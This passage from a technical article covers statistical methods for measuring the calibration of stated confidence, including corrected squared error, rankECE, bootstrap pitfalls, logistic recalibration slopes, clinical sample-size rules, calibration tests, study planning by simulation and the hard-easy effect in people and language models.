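The noise floor shows how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance, but it doesn't give a corrected estimate. Correction is much easier with squared differences. If a bin's true error is δ and its accuracy has a standard error of s, the measured squared error averages exactly δ² + s². Chance adds s² whatever the true error is, so an evaluator can estimate s² and subtract it.

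Bröcker, one of the inventors of consistency bars, proposed a correction of this kind in 2012, as did Ferro and Fricker in the same year. All three worked on weather forecasts. In the form that Kumar and colleagues use, the corrected squared error is

Σ (n_b/n) × [(a_b − c_b)² − a_b(1 − a_b)/(n_b − 1)]

where a_b is the accuracy in a bin and c_b is its mean confidence. The three wide bins of the invented data give the following.

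| Stated confidence | Answers | Squared error | Subtracted for chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or less | 40 | 0.0011 | 0.0054 | −0.0043 |
| 0.90 or 0.95 | 130 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 0.0400 | 0.0055 | 0.0345 |

The correction lowers the average squared error, weighted by bin size, from 0.0068 to 0.0045. The root-mean-square error therefore falls from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

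The corrected value for the lowest bin is negative. The true error can't be negative, but its estimate must sometimes fall below zero to average zero for a calibrated model. The evaluator should keep negative values when adding up the bins and when averaging over several studies, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

The correction is unreliable in very small bins. If every answer in a bin is correct, the formula subtracts nothing, just as the Wald interval has zero width. The correction is undefined for a bin with one answer because the formula divides by zero.

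Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the number of questions needed. To estimate the squared error to within half its true value, the ordinary method needs a number of questions proportional to B, the number of bins, while the corrected method needs a number proportional to √B. Chance adds a small positive amount to every bin, and these amounts accumulate in the ordinary method. After the evaluator subtracts them, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel.

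Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore takes four times as many questions with the ordinary method and twice as many with the corrected one. The result doesn't give the actual number of questions needed, because it involves unknown constants and omits slowly growing factors. It also assumes that the model gives a limited set of probabilities, none of them very rare. In experiments on an image classifier, the correction helped most with many bins or few examples.

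The correction does not apply directly to ordinary ECE, because the amount that chance adds to an absolute difference depends on the true error, which is unknown (see the earlier table). Kumar and colleagues offer a method for ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof that it works in general. An evaluator who reports the corrected root-mean-square error should label it as such, because it is usually larger than the true ECE and readers may compare the two.

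### Choosing the bins by sweeping

Roelofs and colleagues kept the uncorrected formula and used the monotonic sweep to choose the number of equal-count bins. The sweep adds bins until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. In small samples, this usually happens early, which limits the noise.

In simulations based on the ten classifiers, the sweep's estimates were off from the true error by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the corrected estimator with 15 bins. For perfectly calibrated models, however, the corrected estimator had less bias. Calibrated models are best measured with four bins or fewer, and the sweep tends to use more.

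The sweep works best on miscalibrated models, so it is less useful for testing whether a model is calibrated at all. It also has the problems of equal-count bins when many of a language model's confidences are tied. The corrected estimator works with any bins, including one for each stated value, so it is the better default for small studies of stated confidence.

### Multiplying neighbouring errors

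Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without bins. Their measure, rankECE, works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. For each answer, compute the outcome minus the confidence. At a confidence of 0.8, this is +0.2 for a correct answer and −0.8 for a wrong one.
3. Multiply each answer's difference by that of the next answer in the list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of answers.

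This removes the bias because the product of two neighbouring answers' gaps between confidence and outcome averages zero when the model is calibrated. If a calibrated model gives both answers at 0.8, both are correct 64% of the time, and the product is +0.04. One is correct and the other wrong 32% of the time, and the product is −0.16. Both are wrong 4% of the time, and the product is +0.64. The average is 0.0256 − 0.0512 + 0.0256 = 0. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the average would be 0.04, the square of its 20-point error.

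Chatterjee and Barber prove that rankECE never overestimates the true squared error on average. It can underestimate the error, but only slightly if the model's miscalibration changes smoothly with confidence. The uncorrected binned version can overestimate the error on average. For a calibrated model, whose true error is zero, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that this version averages about B/(6n), where B is the number of bins and n is the number of answers. With ten bins and 200 answers, that corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 9 percentage points.

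The comparison used four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. On average, rankECE was closer to the value from the full set of 50,000 reviews than the uncorrected binned estimates were.

A measure that is right on average can still be imprecise in a single small study. Chatterjee and Barber also give a test of perfect calibration based on rankECE. With 200 answers and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a model fails the test only if the measured squared error is above about 0.021, a root-mean-square error of 15 points. For the corrected estimator with ten equal-count bins, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 9 points. RankECE is noisier because it compares only answers with neighbouring confidences, which are few of the possible pairs.

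With rankECE, researchers can detect patterns that ten bins would average away, such as accuracy that swings up and down dozens of times across the scale, but 200 questions are rarely enough to establish such a pattern.

The main version of rankECE also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, although Chatterjee and Barber extend it to handle ties. When many answers share a confidence value, an evaluator can multiply the differences for every pair of them, instead of only for neighbours. The average of these products equals the corrected squared error for that bin, so for stated confidences the older estimator already serves the same purpose and uses more of the data.

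### Why the bootstrap fails near zero

Evaluators often put an interval on ECE by resampling the questions and recomputing it, as with the calibration gap. For a well-calibrated model, this interval is badly misleading.

The observed data already contain chance error. Resampling treats that error as a real feature of the model and adds more. With 200 questions and ten bins, a calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.07, and the resampled values average about 0.10. A typical 95% interval would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.14, although the true value is zero. Because ECE is almost never exactly zero in a resample, a percentile interval can't include zero, however well calibrated the model is.

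Resampling the corrected squared error doesn't solve the problem, because the resampled values centre on the uncorrected estimate. The correction removes the upward bias that resampling adds but not the bias already in the original data.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, confirm by simulation that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when that error is small. Their own interval is for the squared error and starts from an estimate with the chance error removed. Building the interval is difficult because the estimate's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated model, but shrinks faster and follows a different formula for a calibrated one.

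If the estimate is far enough above zero, their method uses the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the estimate is close to zero, the method adjusts the lower limit so that the interval contains no negative values. A separate test then determines whether the interval includes zero, using the standard error that would apply if the model were perfectly calibrated.

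Sun and colleagues prove that the coverage of their intervals approaches the stated level as the number of questions grows, and their simulations support this. Their intervals were shorter than those from two general-purpose alternatives to the bootstrap. But the proof concerns large samples, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage with 200 questions. An evaluator with a small study can check the coverage by simulating models with known calibration errors and the same confidences as the model being tested.

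For the invented answers in three bins, a rough calculation of this kind gives an upper limit of about 0.014 for the squared error. The root-mean-square error could therefore be as high as 12 points, compared with an estimate of 7. The lower limit is close to zero, and it is above zero only because six answers given with full confidence were wrong.

Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval touches zero, a company could argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the data tested. In a small study, this would be very weak evidence of calibration, for the same reason that an interval crossing the diagonal is weak evidence in a single bin. The upper limit is more informative because it shows how much miscalibration the data still allow.

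### How fast the error can shrink

Even with the best number of bins, ordinary ECE approaches the true value slowly. If accuracy changes gradually with confidence, the error from averaging within a bin is at most proportional to 1/B, and the error from chance is proportional to √(B/n). The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of n. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same growth rate for reliability diagrams, and Chatterjee and Barber cite Futami and Fujisawa as recommending it. Both errors are then proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as many questions, which means a study of 200 questions would need 1,600. Halving the error in the calibration gap takes four times as many.

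This rate is a worst-case guarantee that assumes independent answers, continuous confidences, and accuracy that does not jump between nearby confidences. It applies to the uncorrected measure and does not limit every method. The estimate may be more accurate for a particular model. For instance, if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, wide bins cause no averaging error, so a few bins are enough.

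Unless we assume that accuracy changes gradually with confidence, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof that, for any estimator of the squared calibration error and any number of questions, there is some pattern of outcomes for which the estimator is off by a fixed amount on average. That amount is at least 0.125 if the model's confidences include a range around 0.5. When no confidence repeats, a model could be right every time at 0.7312 and wrong every time at 0.7313, and no finite sample would be enough to detect this.

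Language models that state their confidence in round numbers avoid this problem, because the evaluator can give each value its own bin instead of averaging different values together. With k distinct values and n questions, the remaining error from chance is proportional to √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

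## How many questions are needed to judge a whole calibration curve

The number of questions needed depends on how complicated the evaluator allows the calibration curve to be. If accuracy could be anything at any confidence level, each level needs enough answers to estimate its accuracy separately. If the evaluator assumes a simple, smooth curve described by two numbers, every answer helps to estimate them.

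### Describing the curve with two numbers

Medical statisticians usually get those two numbers from logistic recalibration:

logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(confidence)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is 2.2. Any logistic regression program can estimate a and b from the outcomes and confidences.

If a = 0 and b = 1, the curve lies on the diagonal. If b = 1 and a is negative, the model is overconfident at every level, because the true odds of being right are the stated odds multiplied by eᵃ. The slope b measures whether the confidences are too extreme. If a = 0, a slope below 1 means that high confidences are too high and low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means that the model is too cautious at both ends.

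The next table shows the true accuracy of two miscalibrated models. The first model's stated odds are 1.5 times too high everywhere, and the second model has a slope of 0.8.

| Stated confidence | a = −0.41, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.70 | 61% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 73% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

At confidence levels of 0.90 and above, where language models give most of their answers, the two curves are less than two points apart. They differ mainly at low confidence, so a study with few low-confidence answers can hardly distinguish them.

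This also makes *a* hard to estimate. When *b* is free to vary, *a* is the logit of the accuracy at a confidence of 0.5, which may be far from most of the data. It is better to estimate *a* with *b* fixed at 1, as clinical researchers do, and to report *b* separately.

### How precisely a study estimates the slope

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the standard error of b. The standard error depends on the number of answers, the spread of the confidences on the logit scale, and how uncertain the outcomes are.

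The table applies their formula to two perfectly calibrated models that are both right 90% of the time. The first model's confidences have the same distribution as those of the 200 invented answers in the earlier sections, with 1.00 counted as 0.99. The second model's confidences are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, in equal proportions. The questions are independent.

| Questions | Expected wrong answers | 95% interval for b, wide spread of confidences | 95% interval for b, narrow spread |
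|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | ±0.70 | ±1.49 |
| 200 | 20 | ±0.49 | ±1.06 |
| 500 | 50 | ±0.31 | ±0.67 |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±0.22 | ±0.47 |

With 200 questions and the wider spread, a calibrated model would typically get an interval for the slope from about 0.5 to 1.5. A slope of 0.5 with a = 0 would mean that answers given at 95% confidence are right only 81% of the time. The same precision takes more than four times as many questions with the narrow spread, because a slope is hard to estimate from confidence levels that are close together.

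These figures are based on large-sample approximations. With only ten wrong answers, the real interval can be lopsided and its coverage poor, so an evaluator planning a study that small should check the interval by simulation.

### Confidences of 0 and 100%

The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the regression cannot use answers with a stated confidence of 0% or 100%. Analysts commonly replace these values with slightly less extreme ones, but the choice of replacement can determine the result. In the invented data, the model stated 100% confidence in 30 of its 200 answers and got 24 of those 30 right.

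| Treatment of the 30 answers at 1.00 | Estimated b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.70 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Replaced with 0.99 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 |
| Replaced with 0.995 | 0.16 | −0.15 to 0.47 |
| Replaced with 0.999 | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.28 |

The replacements put the six confident mistakes far out on the logit scale, where they flatten the whole fitted line. With 0.99 as the replacement, the fitted accuracy is 90% at the highest confidence, where the model got 80% right, and 74% at a confidence of 0.50, where it got two out of four right. A slope and an intercept cannot describe a curve that is roughly calibrated up to 0.95 and then drops.

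It is safest to leave answers at exactly 0 or 100% out of the regression and report their accuracy separately, with its own interval. An evaluator who has to include them should choose the replacement values before grading. If the model's answers are in whole percentages, the 0.995 suggested for the noise floor is a natural choice for 100%.

### What clinical researchers recommend

Medical researchers have studied this sample-size problem longer than AI researchers have. They test formulas that predict a patient's risk on new patients, and count events (patients who have the outcome) and non-events separately.

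In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (2005), Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues used a model that predicts whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. They simulated patients whose outcomes followed an altered version of the model and checked how often standard tests detected the difference. The tests needed 111 events to have 80% power to detect odds that were 1.5 times too high. They suggest at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and warn that some research questions need many more.

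A thesis version of the study, *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*, calculates that detecting a calibration slope of 0.8 takes 882 patients, 397 of them with the event. With 100 patients, none of the measures tested had more than 20% power to detect it.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, looked at precision instead of power. They used the records of more than two million British patients to test six published models for predicting heart disease or diabetes. For each model, they drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and compared the results with those from the full data. They recommend at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. For three of the models, 100 events were enough to assess the calibration curve accurately.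 For a model of heart disease in women, even samples with 1,000 events did not fully capture how much the model overestimated high risks.

The minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events cited earlier comes from *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) and applies to flexible curves, which are not defined by an intercept and slope alone. In the paper's simulations, flexible curves from 100 patients were unstable even when the model was sound. Van Calster and colleagues say the intercept and slope may be preferable for small samples, although they call calibration on those two measures "weak".

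Later work moved away from fixed minimums. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread, and that calibration measures often need more than 200 events and 200 non-events. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, Riley and colleagues calculate that an interval of ±0.1 for the calibration slope requires 2,407 patients, about 529 of them with the condition.

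Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how sample size affects the calibration curve. They simulated 100 studies at each of several sizes, using a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients and assuming it was perfectly calibrated. They then drew the 100 curves for each size on top of one another.

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the observed curves (percentage points) |
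|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

With the old minimum of 100 events, the curve could therefore look badly wrong even if the model were perfect. With 949 patients, the interval for the slope is ±0.15. Increasing the sample to 2,137 narrows the interval to ±0.10 but improves the curves only a little, and the researchers doubt that this would justify the extra cost.

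### Counting wrong answers

According to the thesis version of Vergouwe and colleagues' study, power depends on the rarer outcome. For a language model that is usually right, the rarer outcome is a wrong answer.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers in 200 questions | Questions for 100 wrong answers | Questions for 200 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 250 | 500 |
| 80% | 40 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
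| 95% | 10 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If a model is right less than half the time, as on a very hard benchmark, correct answers are the limiting quantity instead.

Wrong answers matter so much because they carry most of the information about the top of the curve. A calibrated model with 100 answers at 95% confidence makes five mistakes on average, and a model that is wrong twice as often makes ten. Both counts vary enough by chance that 100 answers often can't distinguish the two models. The average calibration gap is easier to measure at high accuracy, because its standard error in percentage points shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A study with 20 wrong answers may therefore measure the average gap well but show little about the curve's shape.

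A better model also makes fewer mistakes on the same questions. The same benchmark might give 100 errors for last year's model and 30 for this year's, which would make the evaluation of the newer model's curve much less precise.

The clinical minimums don't transfer exactly, for several reasons:

- Clinical risks usually vary continuously, while stated confidences pile up on a few high values. The two spreads in the slope table show that 100 wrong answers can give an interval of ±0.22 or ±0.47.
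- Many clinical models are themselves logistic regressions, so a straight line on the logit scale is a natural way for them to go wrong. Nothing guarantees this for a number that a language model writes down.
- Collins and colleagues' models predict the time until an event, and the authors note that models for yes-or-no outcomes need further study.
- The formulas treat patients as independent, so wrong answers to questions that share a passage or template count for less.

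These minimums are most useful as a warning that a study is too small. A study with 20 wrong answers is well below the lowest of them, and no curve-fitting method will make up for that.

### Testing for miscalibration

A calibration test calculates how often a perfectly calibrated model would produce results at least as bad as the observed ones. Tests differ in how they measure "bad", and each fails to detect some kinds of miscalibration.

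Spiegelhalter's z compares the Brier score with the value expected from a calibrated model that gives the same confidences. With confidence cᵢ and outcome yᵢ,

z = Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(1 − 2cᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − 2cᵢ)² cᵢ(1 − cᵢ))

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A positive z means that the Brier score is worse than expected.

For the 170 invented answers with a confidence below 1.00, the numerator of z is 4.57. Nearly all of it comes from the answers at 0.95, where the model got 71 of 80 right instead of the expected 76, which contributes (−5) × (−0.9) = 4.5. The denominator is 2.76, so z is 1.66 and the p-value is about 0.10. Including the 30 answers at 1.00, counted as 0.995, raises z to 3.7. Six of those 30 were wrong, and the evidence of miscalibration depends on them.

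The factor (1 − 2cᵢ) is zero at a confidence of 0.5, so those answers don't affect z. Errors elsewhere can also cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9, of which 85 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 80 are right. The first group adds 4 to the numerator and the second subtracts 4, so z is zero, although the model is 20 points underconfident at 0.6.

The joint recalibration test checks whether a = 0 and b = 1. It compares how well the diagonal and the fitted line each match the data, using a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is sensitive to a general shift and to confidences that are too extreme, but it can miss a dip or bump at one confidence level.

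The Hosmer-Lemeshow test puts the answers into groups and compares the number right, O, with the number expected, E:

Σ (O − E)² / (n × c̄ × (1 − c̄))

where n is the number of answers in a group and c̄ is their mean confidence. For the 170 answers in three groups (up to 0.85, 0.90, and 0.95), the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 6.6 = 7.0.

The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom. Sun and colleagues describe the version of the test used to check a logistic regression, which has two fewer degrees of freedom than groups because the same data were used to fit the probabilities. A language model's confidences are not fitted to the test questions, so the degrees of freedom should equal the number of groups, as in the thesis version of Vergouwe and colleagues' study. The result here is not significant, because the threshold with three degrees of freedom is 7.8. Subtracting two would lower the threshold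 to 3.8, and the same data would seem to show miscalibration.

The chi-square table is also meaningless for a group with few expected mistakes. If the 30 answers at 1.00 are included as a fourth group, again counted as 0.995, they add 229 to the sum, because the calibrated model would make only 0.15 mistakes on them on average.

Because the test allows for a different error in each group, it has little power to detect an error shared by all of them. In the thesis simulations with 100 patients and predicted odds twice as high as the true odds, it detected the problem 38% of the time, compared with 71% for the joint test. Its developers recommend using it only for model development.

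*T-Cal* (2022) tests calibration with a corrected squared error of the kind described earlier, adding up the products for every pair of answers in each bin. Using more bins increases the chance variation in the total, which makes small calibration errors harder to detect. Coarse bins hide errors that change sign within a bin.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, use a running total instead of bins. They sort the answers from lowest to highest confidence and add up each outcome minus its confidence. If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. A steady slope over a range of confidences indicates miscalibration in that range. One of their measures is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by the standard deviation of the final total under perfect calibration. For a calibrated model and many answers,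 this ratio averages about 1.25 and exceeds 2.24 5% of the time.

Their method assumes that no two confidences are equal and orders ties at random. When stated confidences are round numbers, an evaluator can avoid the random ordering by reading the running total only after the last answer at each value. For the 170 answers, the largest distance is 5.3 answers and the ratio is 1.3, which is typical of a calibrated model. Including the answers at 1.00, treated as 0.995, raises the ratio to 2.8. The running total can miss errors that affect only a few answers, and errors that alternate in direction, because these keep bringing it back to zero.

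Any of these statistics can replace ECE in the simulation that gives the noise floor and its p-value. This resampling test avoids the normal and chi-square approximations, which are doubtful when there are few wrong answers. It can still detect only the kinds of miscalibration that the chosen statistic measures.

With a few hundred questions, the joint test is a reasonable main test, along with a separate check of answers given at 100% confidence. The evaluator has to choose both the test and the bins before seeing the outcomes.

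### Showing that a model is well calibrated

A nonsignificant test is weak evidence of calibration, as is an interval that crosses the diagonal. If the model whose odds are 1.5 times too high had the confidences in the invented data, it would be overconfident by 3.7 points on average. With 200 questions, a test of the calibration gap would detect this about 46% of the time, so more than half of such studies would report no significant miscalibration.

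An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie within a tolerance fixed in advance, as recommended earlier for a single bin. With a margin of 5 points, the test supports a claim of good average calibration only if the 90% interval for the calibration gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against overconfidence above the margin and one against underconfidence below it. If the true gap is zero, the number of questions for 80% power is

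n = (2.93 × sd(d)/margin)²

where sd(d) is the standard deviation of confidence minus outcome. For a calibrated model with the invented data's confidences, sd(d) is 0.28, so a 5-point margin takes about 275 questions and a 3-point margin about 760. Any true gap, even one inside the margin, raises these numbers.

Passing this test shows only that the average is about right. To judge the whole curve, the evaluator can test several confidence levels with the same margin and require every level to pass. This needs no Bonferroni correction because the curve fails if any level fails, but it has less power than testing any one level alone.

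The next table gives the total number of questions needed at each confidence level for 80% power and a 5-point margin, assuming perfect calibration and the wide spread of confidences from the slope table. The middle column uses only answers at exactly that confidence. The last column uses the logistic curve fitted to all the answers.

| Stated confidence | Using answers at that level only | Using the logistic curve |
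|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 27,000 | 7,600 |
| 0.70 | 18,000 | 3,800 |
| 0.80 | 9,100 | 1,300 |
| 0.90 | 1,230 | 390 |

The totals are so large at low confidence levels because the model gives only 3% of its answers at 0.60 and 4% at 0.70. A study of 1,000 questions could reasonably report good calibration at 0.90 and draw no conclusions about confidence levels below 0.80.

The reduction in questions in the last column comes entirely from assuming that the curve is straight on the logit scale. The drop at 1.00 in the invented data shows how that assumption can fail. A study too small to estimate each level separately is usually also too small to check the assumption.

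### Planning by simulation

Formulas cover only simple cases. Snell and colleagues instead recommend simulating the planned study and increasing its size until the results are precise enough. The steps for a calibration evaluation with a power target are as follows.

1. Assume a distribution of confidences, preferably from a pilot. The pilot needs no grading for this step, because only the confidences matter.
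2. Describe the smallest miscalibration that would matter, as a true accuracy for each confidence. A slope of 0.8 is one example, and 80% accuracy at a stated 100% is another.
3. Choose a starting number of questions, draw that many confidences, and draw a right or wrong outcome for each from its assumed accuracy.
4. Run the exact analysis planned for the real data, including the treatment of 100% confidences, and record whether it detects the miscalibration.
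5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of detections is the power, and with 1,000 repeats an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points.
6. Increase the number of questions until the power reaches 80%.
7. Repeat the simulation with a perfectly calibrated model. If the test raises an alarm much more than 5% of the time, it needs a different threshold.

If questions come in groups, the simulation has to draw groups whose outcomes are correlated, or the planned study will be too small. It should also include a few other confidence distributions, because a model released after the pilot may give 100% confidence much more often.

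For studies meant to show a curve, Riley and colleagues' later paper suggests simulating the study 100 or 200 times and drawing all the curves on one plot. Researchers can then see what the published diagram might look like, without having to settle on the right interval for b. If curves from a perfectly calibrated model stray 15 points from the diagonal at the confidence levels that users rely on, the study needs more questions.

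These approximate figures use the confidences in the invented data. If the odds are 1.5 times too high everywhere, a test of the average gap needs about 500 questions, nearly 70 of them answered wrongly. If the slope is 0.8, establishing the slope itself takes about 1,800 questions, about 245 of them answered wrongly. The average overconfidence is almost the same in both cases (3.7 and 3.6 points), so the extra 1,300 questions are needed only to establish the shape of the curve.

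## Choosing question categories and difficulty

The sample sizes in the earlier sections apply only if the questions represent the population an evaluator cares about. If they don't, adding more questions gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population. The same model can look overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident depending on which questions the evaluator picks.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

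Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right and 90% of easy ones, and the population contains equal numbers of both. It correctly classifies 75% of each kind as easy or hard. Three quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are therefore easy, so it gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them right. By the same calculation, its accuracy is 60% on the questions it classifies as hard. If it states 80% confidence when it classifies a question as easy and 60% when it classifies one as hard, it is perfectly calibrated.

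An evaluator who splits the same answers by actual difficulty gets a different picture.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Hard | 65% | 50% | +15 |
| Easy | 75% | 90% | −15 |

A quarter of the hard questions seem easy and get a confidence of 80%, which pulls the mean for hard questions up to 65%. The reverse happens with easy questions. An evaluator would report 15 points of overconfidence after asking only hard questions, or 15 points of underconfidence after asking only easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

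More generally, suppose mean confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy, and the two are equal at an accuracy of m. For a set of questions with accuracy a,

gap = (1 − b) × (m − a)

In the example, b is 0.25 and m is 70%, so the gap on hard questions is 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. If the model's impression of difficulty were right 95% of the time, b would be 0.81 and the gap would shrink to about 4 points. The size of the effect therefore depends on how well a model recognises hard questions, and the effect can be large even if the model is not overconfident in general.

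The overconfidence still matters to someone who asks only hard questions, because the answers they get with 80% confidence are right half the time.

### Trick questions and random samples

Psychologists found the hard-easy effect in people long before anyone tested language models. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more right (described in Juslin, Winman and Olsson, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, 2000). Many researchers attributed the overconfidence to flaws in thinking, such as a tendency to recall only the facts that support one's answer.

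Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger relies on a clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience will be about 91% confident in choosing the city with the team, and so well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. On those questions the usual clues fail more often, while confidence stays the same.

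They tested this on 80 students. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 possible pairs, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 | 72.4% |
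| 300 random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 | 90.8% |

Accuracy differed by 19 points between the two sets, but confidence differed by only 4. Warning students about overconfidence made no difference, and offering a prize for the best performance did not reduce it.

The near-zero gap is less precise than 300 questions would suggest, because each city appears in 24 pairs and a mistaken belief about one city can produce many wrong answers. All 80 students answered the same questions, so adding students could not reduce this uncertainty, and neither could running a model repeatedly on the same questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues provided more convincing evidence by repeating the experiment with 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities. On the same confidence scale, overconfidence was about 2 points on the random pairs and 16 on the general-knowledge questions.

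Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They found overconfidence on three topics about US states, where accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49%. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to address difficulty by picking 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and people were just as overconfident on these. That result fits both explanations, because choosing pairs that people got wrong makes the set both selected and harder.

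Juslin argued in 1994 that informal selection of questions causes overconfidence. By 2000, there were enough studies to compare, and he and his colleagues reviewed them. They counted a question set as representative only if the researchers had defined a population of questions and drawn from it at random.

| Measure | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data sets | 95 | 35 |
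| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Overconfidence in sets matched at 65% accuracy (points) | 10 | 5 |

In the last row, selection and difficulty both appear to contribute to overconfidence. At the same accuracy, selected questions produced about 5 points more overconfidence than representative ones, with a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points. But the hard representative sets also showed 5 points of overconfidence. The comparison comes from one side of the dispute, and only 12 representative sets were hard enough to match. The studies also differed in many ways besides question selection.

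### Noise that looks like a hard-easy effect

In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in reported confidence can create apparent overconfidence even if the underlying judgement is sound. The same happens when a study estimates a model's confidence from only ten replies. Answers whose measured confidence is too high by chance look overconfident, and those whose measured confidence is too low look underconfident, although the average gap is zero.

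Near the ends of the scale, random error also shifts the average reported confidence. If a model has a 98% chance of being right, its reported confidence can be at most 2 points too high but can be far too low. When the model is guessing on a two-option question, its reported confidence can't sensibly fall below 50%, so random error can only raise it. Juslin and colleagues estimated that in people this effect alone produces about 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

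Small categories create another false effect, because evaluators use measured accuracy both to decide which categories are hard and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% in each of ten categories, with 20 questions per category. Measured accuracy will vary between categories by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A category where the model gets 13 of 20 right will seem hard and show 10 points of overconfidence. A plot of the gap against accuracy will slope steeply downwards, even though all ten categories are identical.

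*Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments that used methods for separating real effects from statistically inevitable ones. One method splits the questions on each topic in half, measures difficulty on one half and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other, then swaps the halves. According to Juslin and colleagues, the hard-easy effect across eight topics was no longer significant after this correction.

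Juslin and colleagues applied the same correction to 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory. Before any correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. Splitting the questions reduced this to 4.2 points, and correcting for the ends of the scale as well reduced it to 2.0. They concluded that the effect almost disappears. However, the 95% interval for the final figure runs from −0.7 to +4.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with most of the original effect.

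Splitting the questions can also overcorrect. Measurement error in the half used to rank difficulty exaggerates the differences between hard and easy topics, which flattens the estimated slope. Without splitting, the estimated slope is too steep. An evaluator with small categories can report both estimates, since the true slope usually lies between them.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before testing eleven language models for the hard-easy effect on six sets of questions. The table shows the published figures averaged across the eleven models, with each result rounded separately. The second column gives the number of questions left after the researchers removed unusable answers.

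| Question set | Questions kept | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 86 of 230 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval, judging supplied answers | 1,790 of 2,000 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 2,503 of 3,270 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
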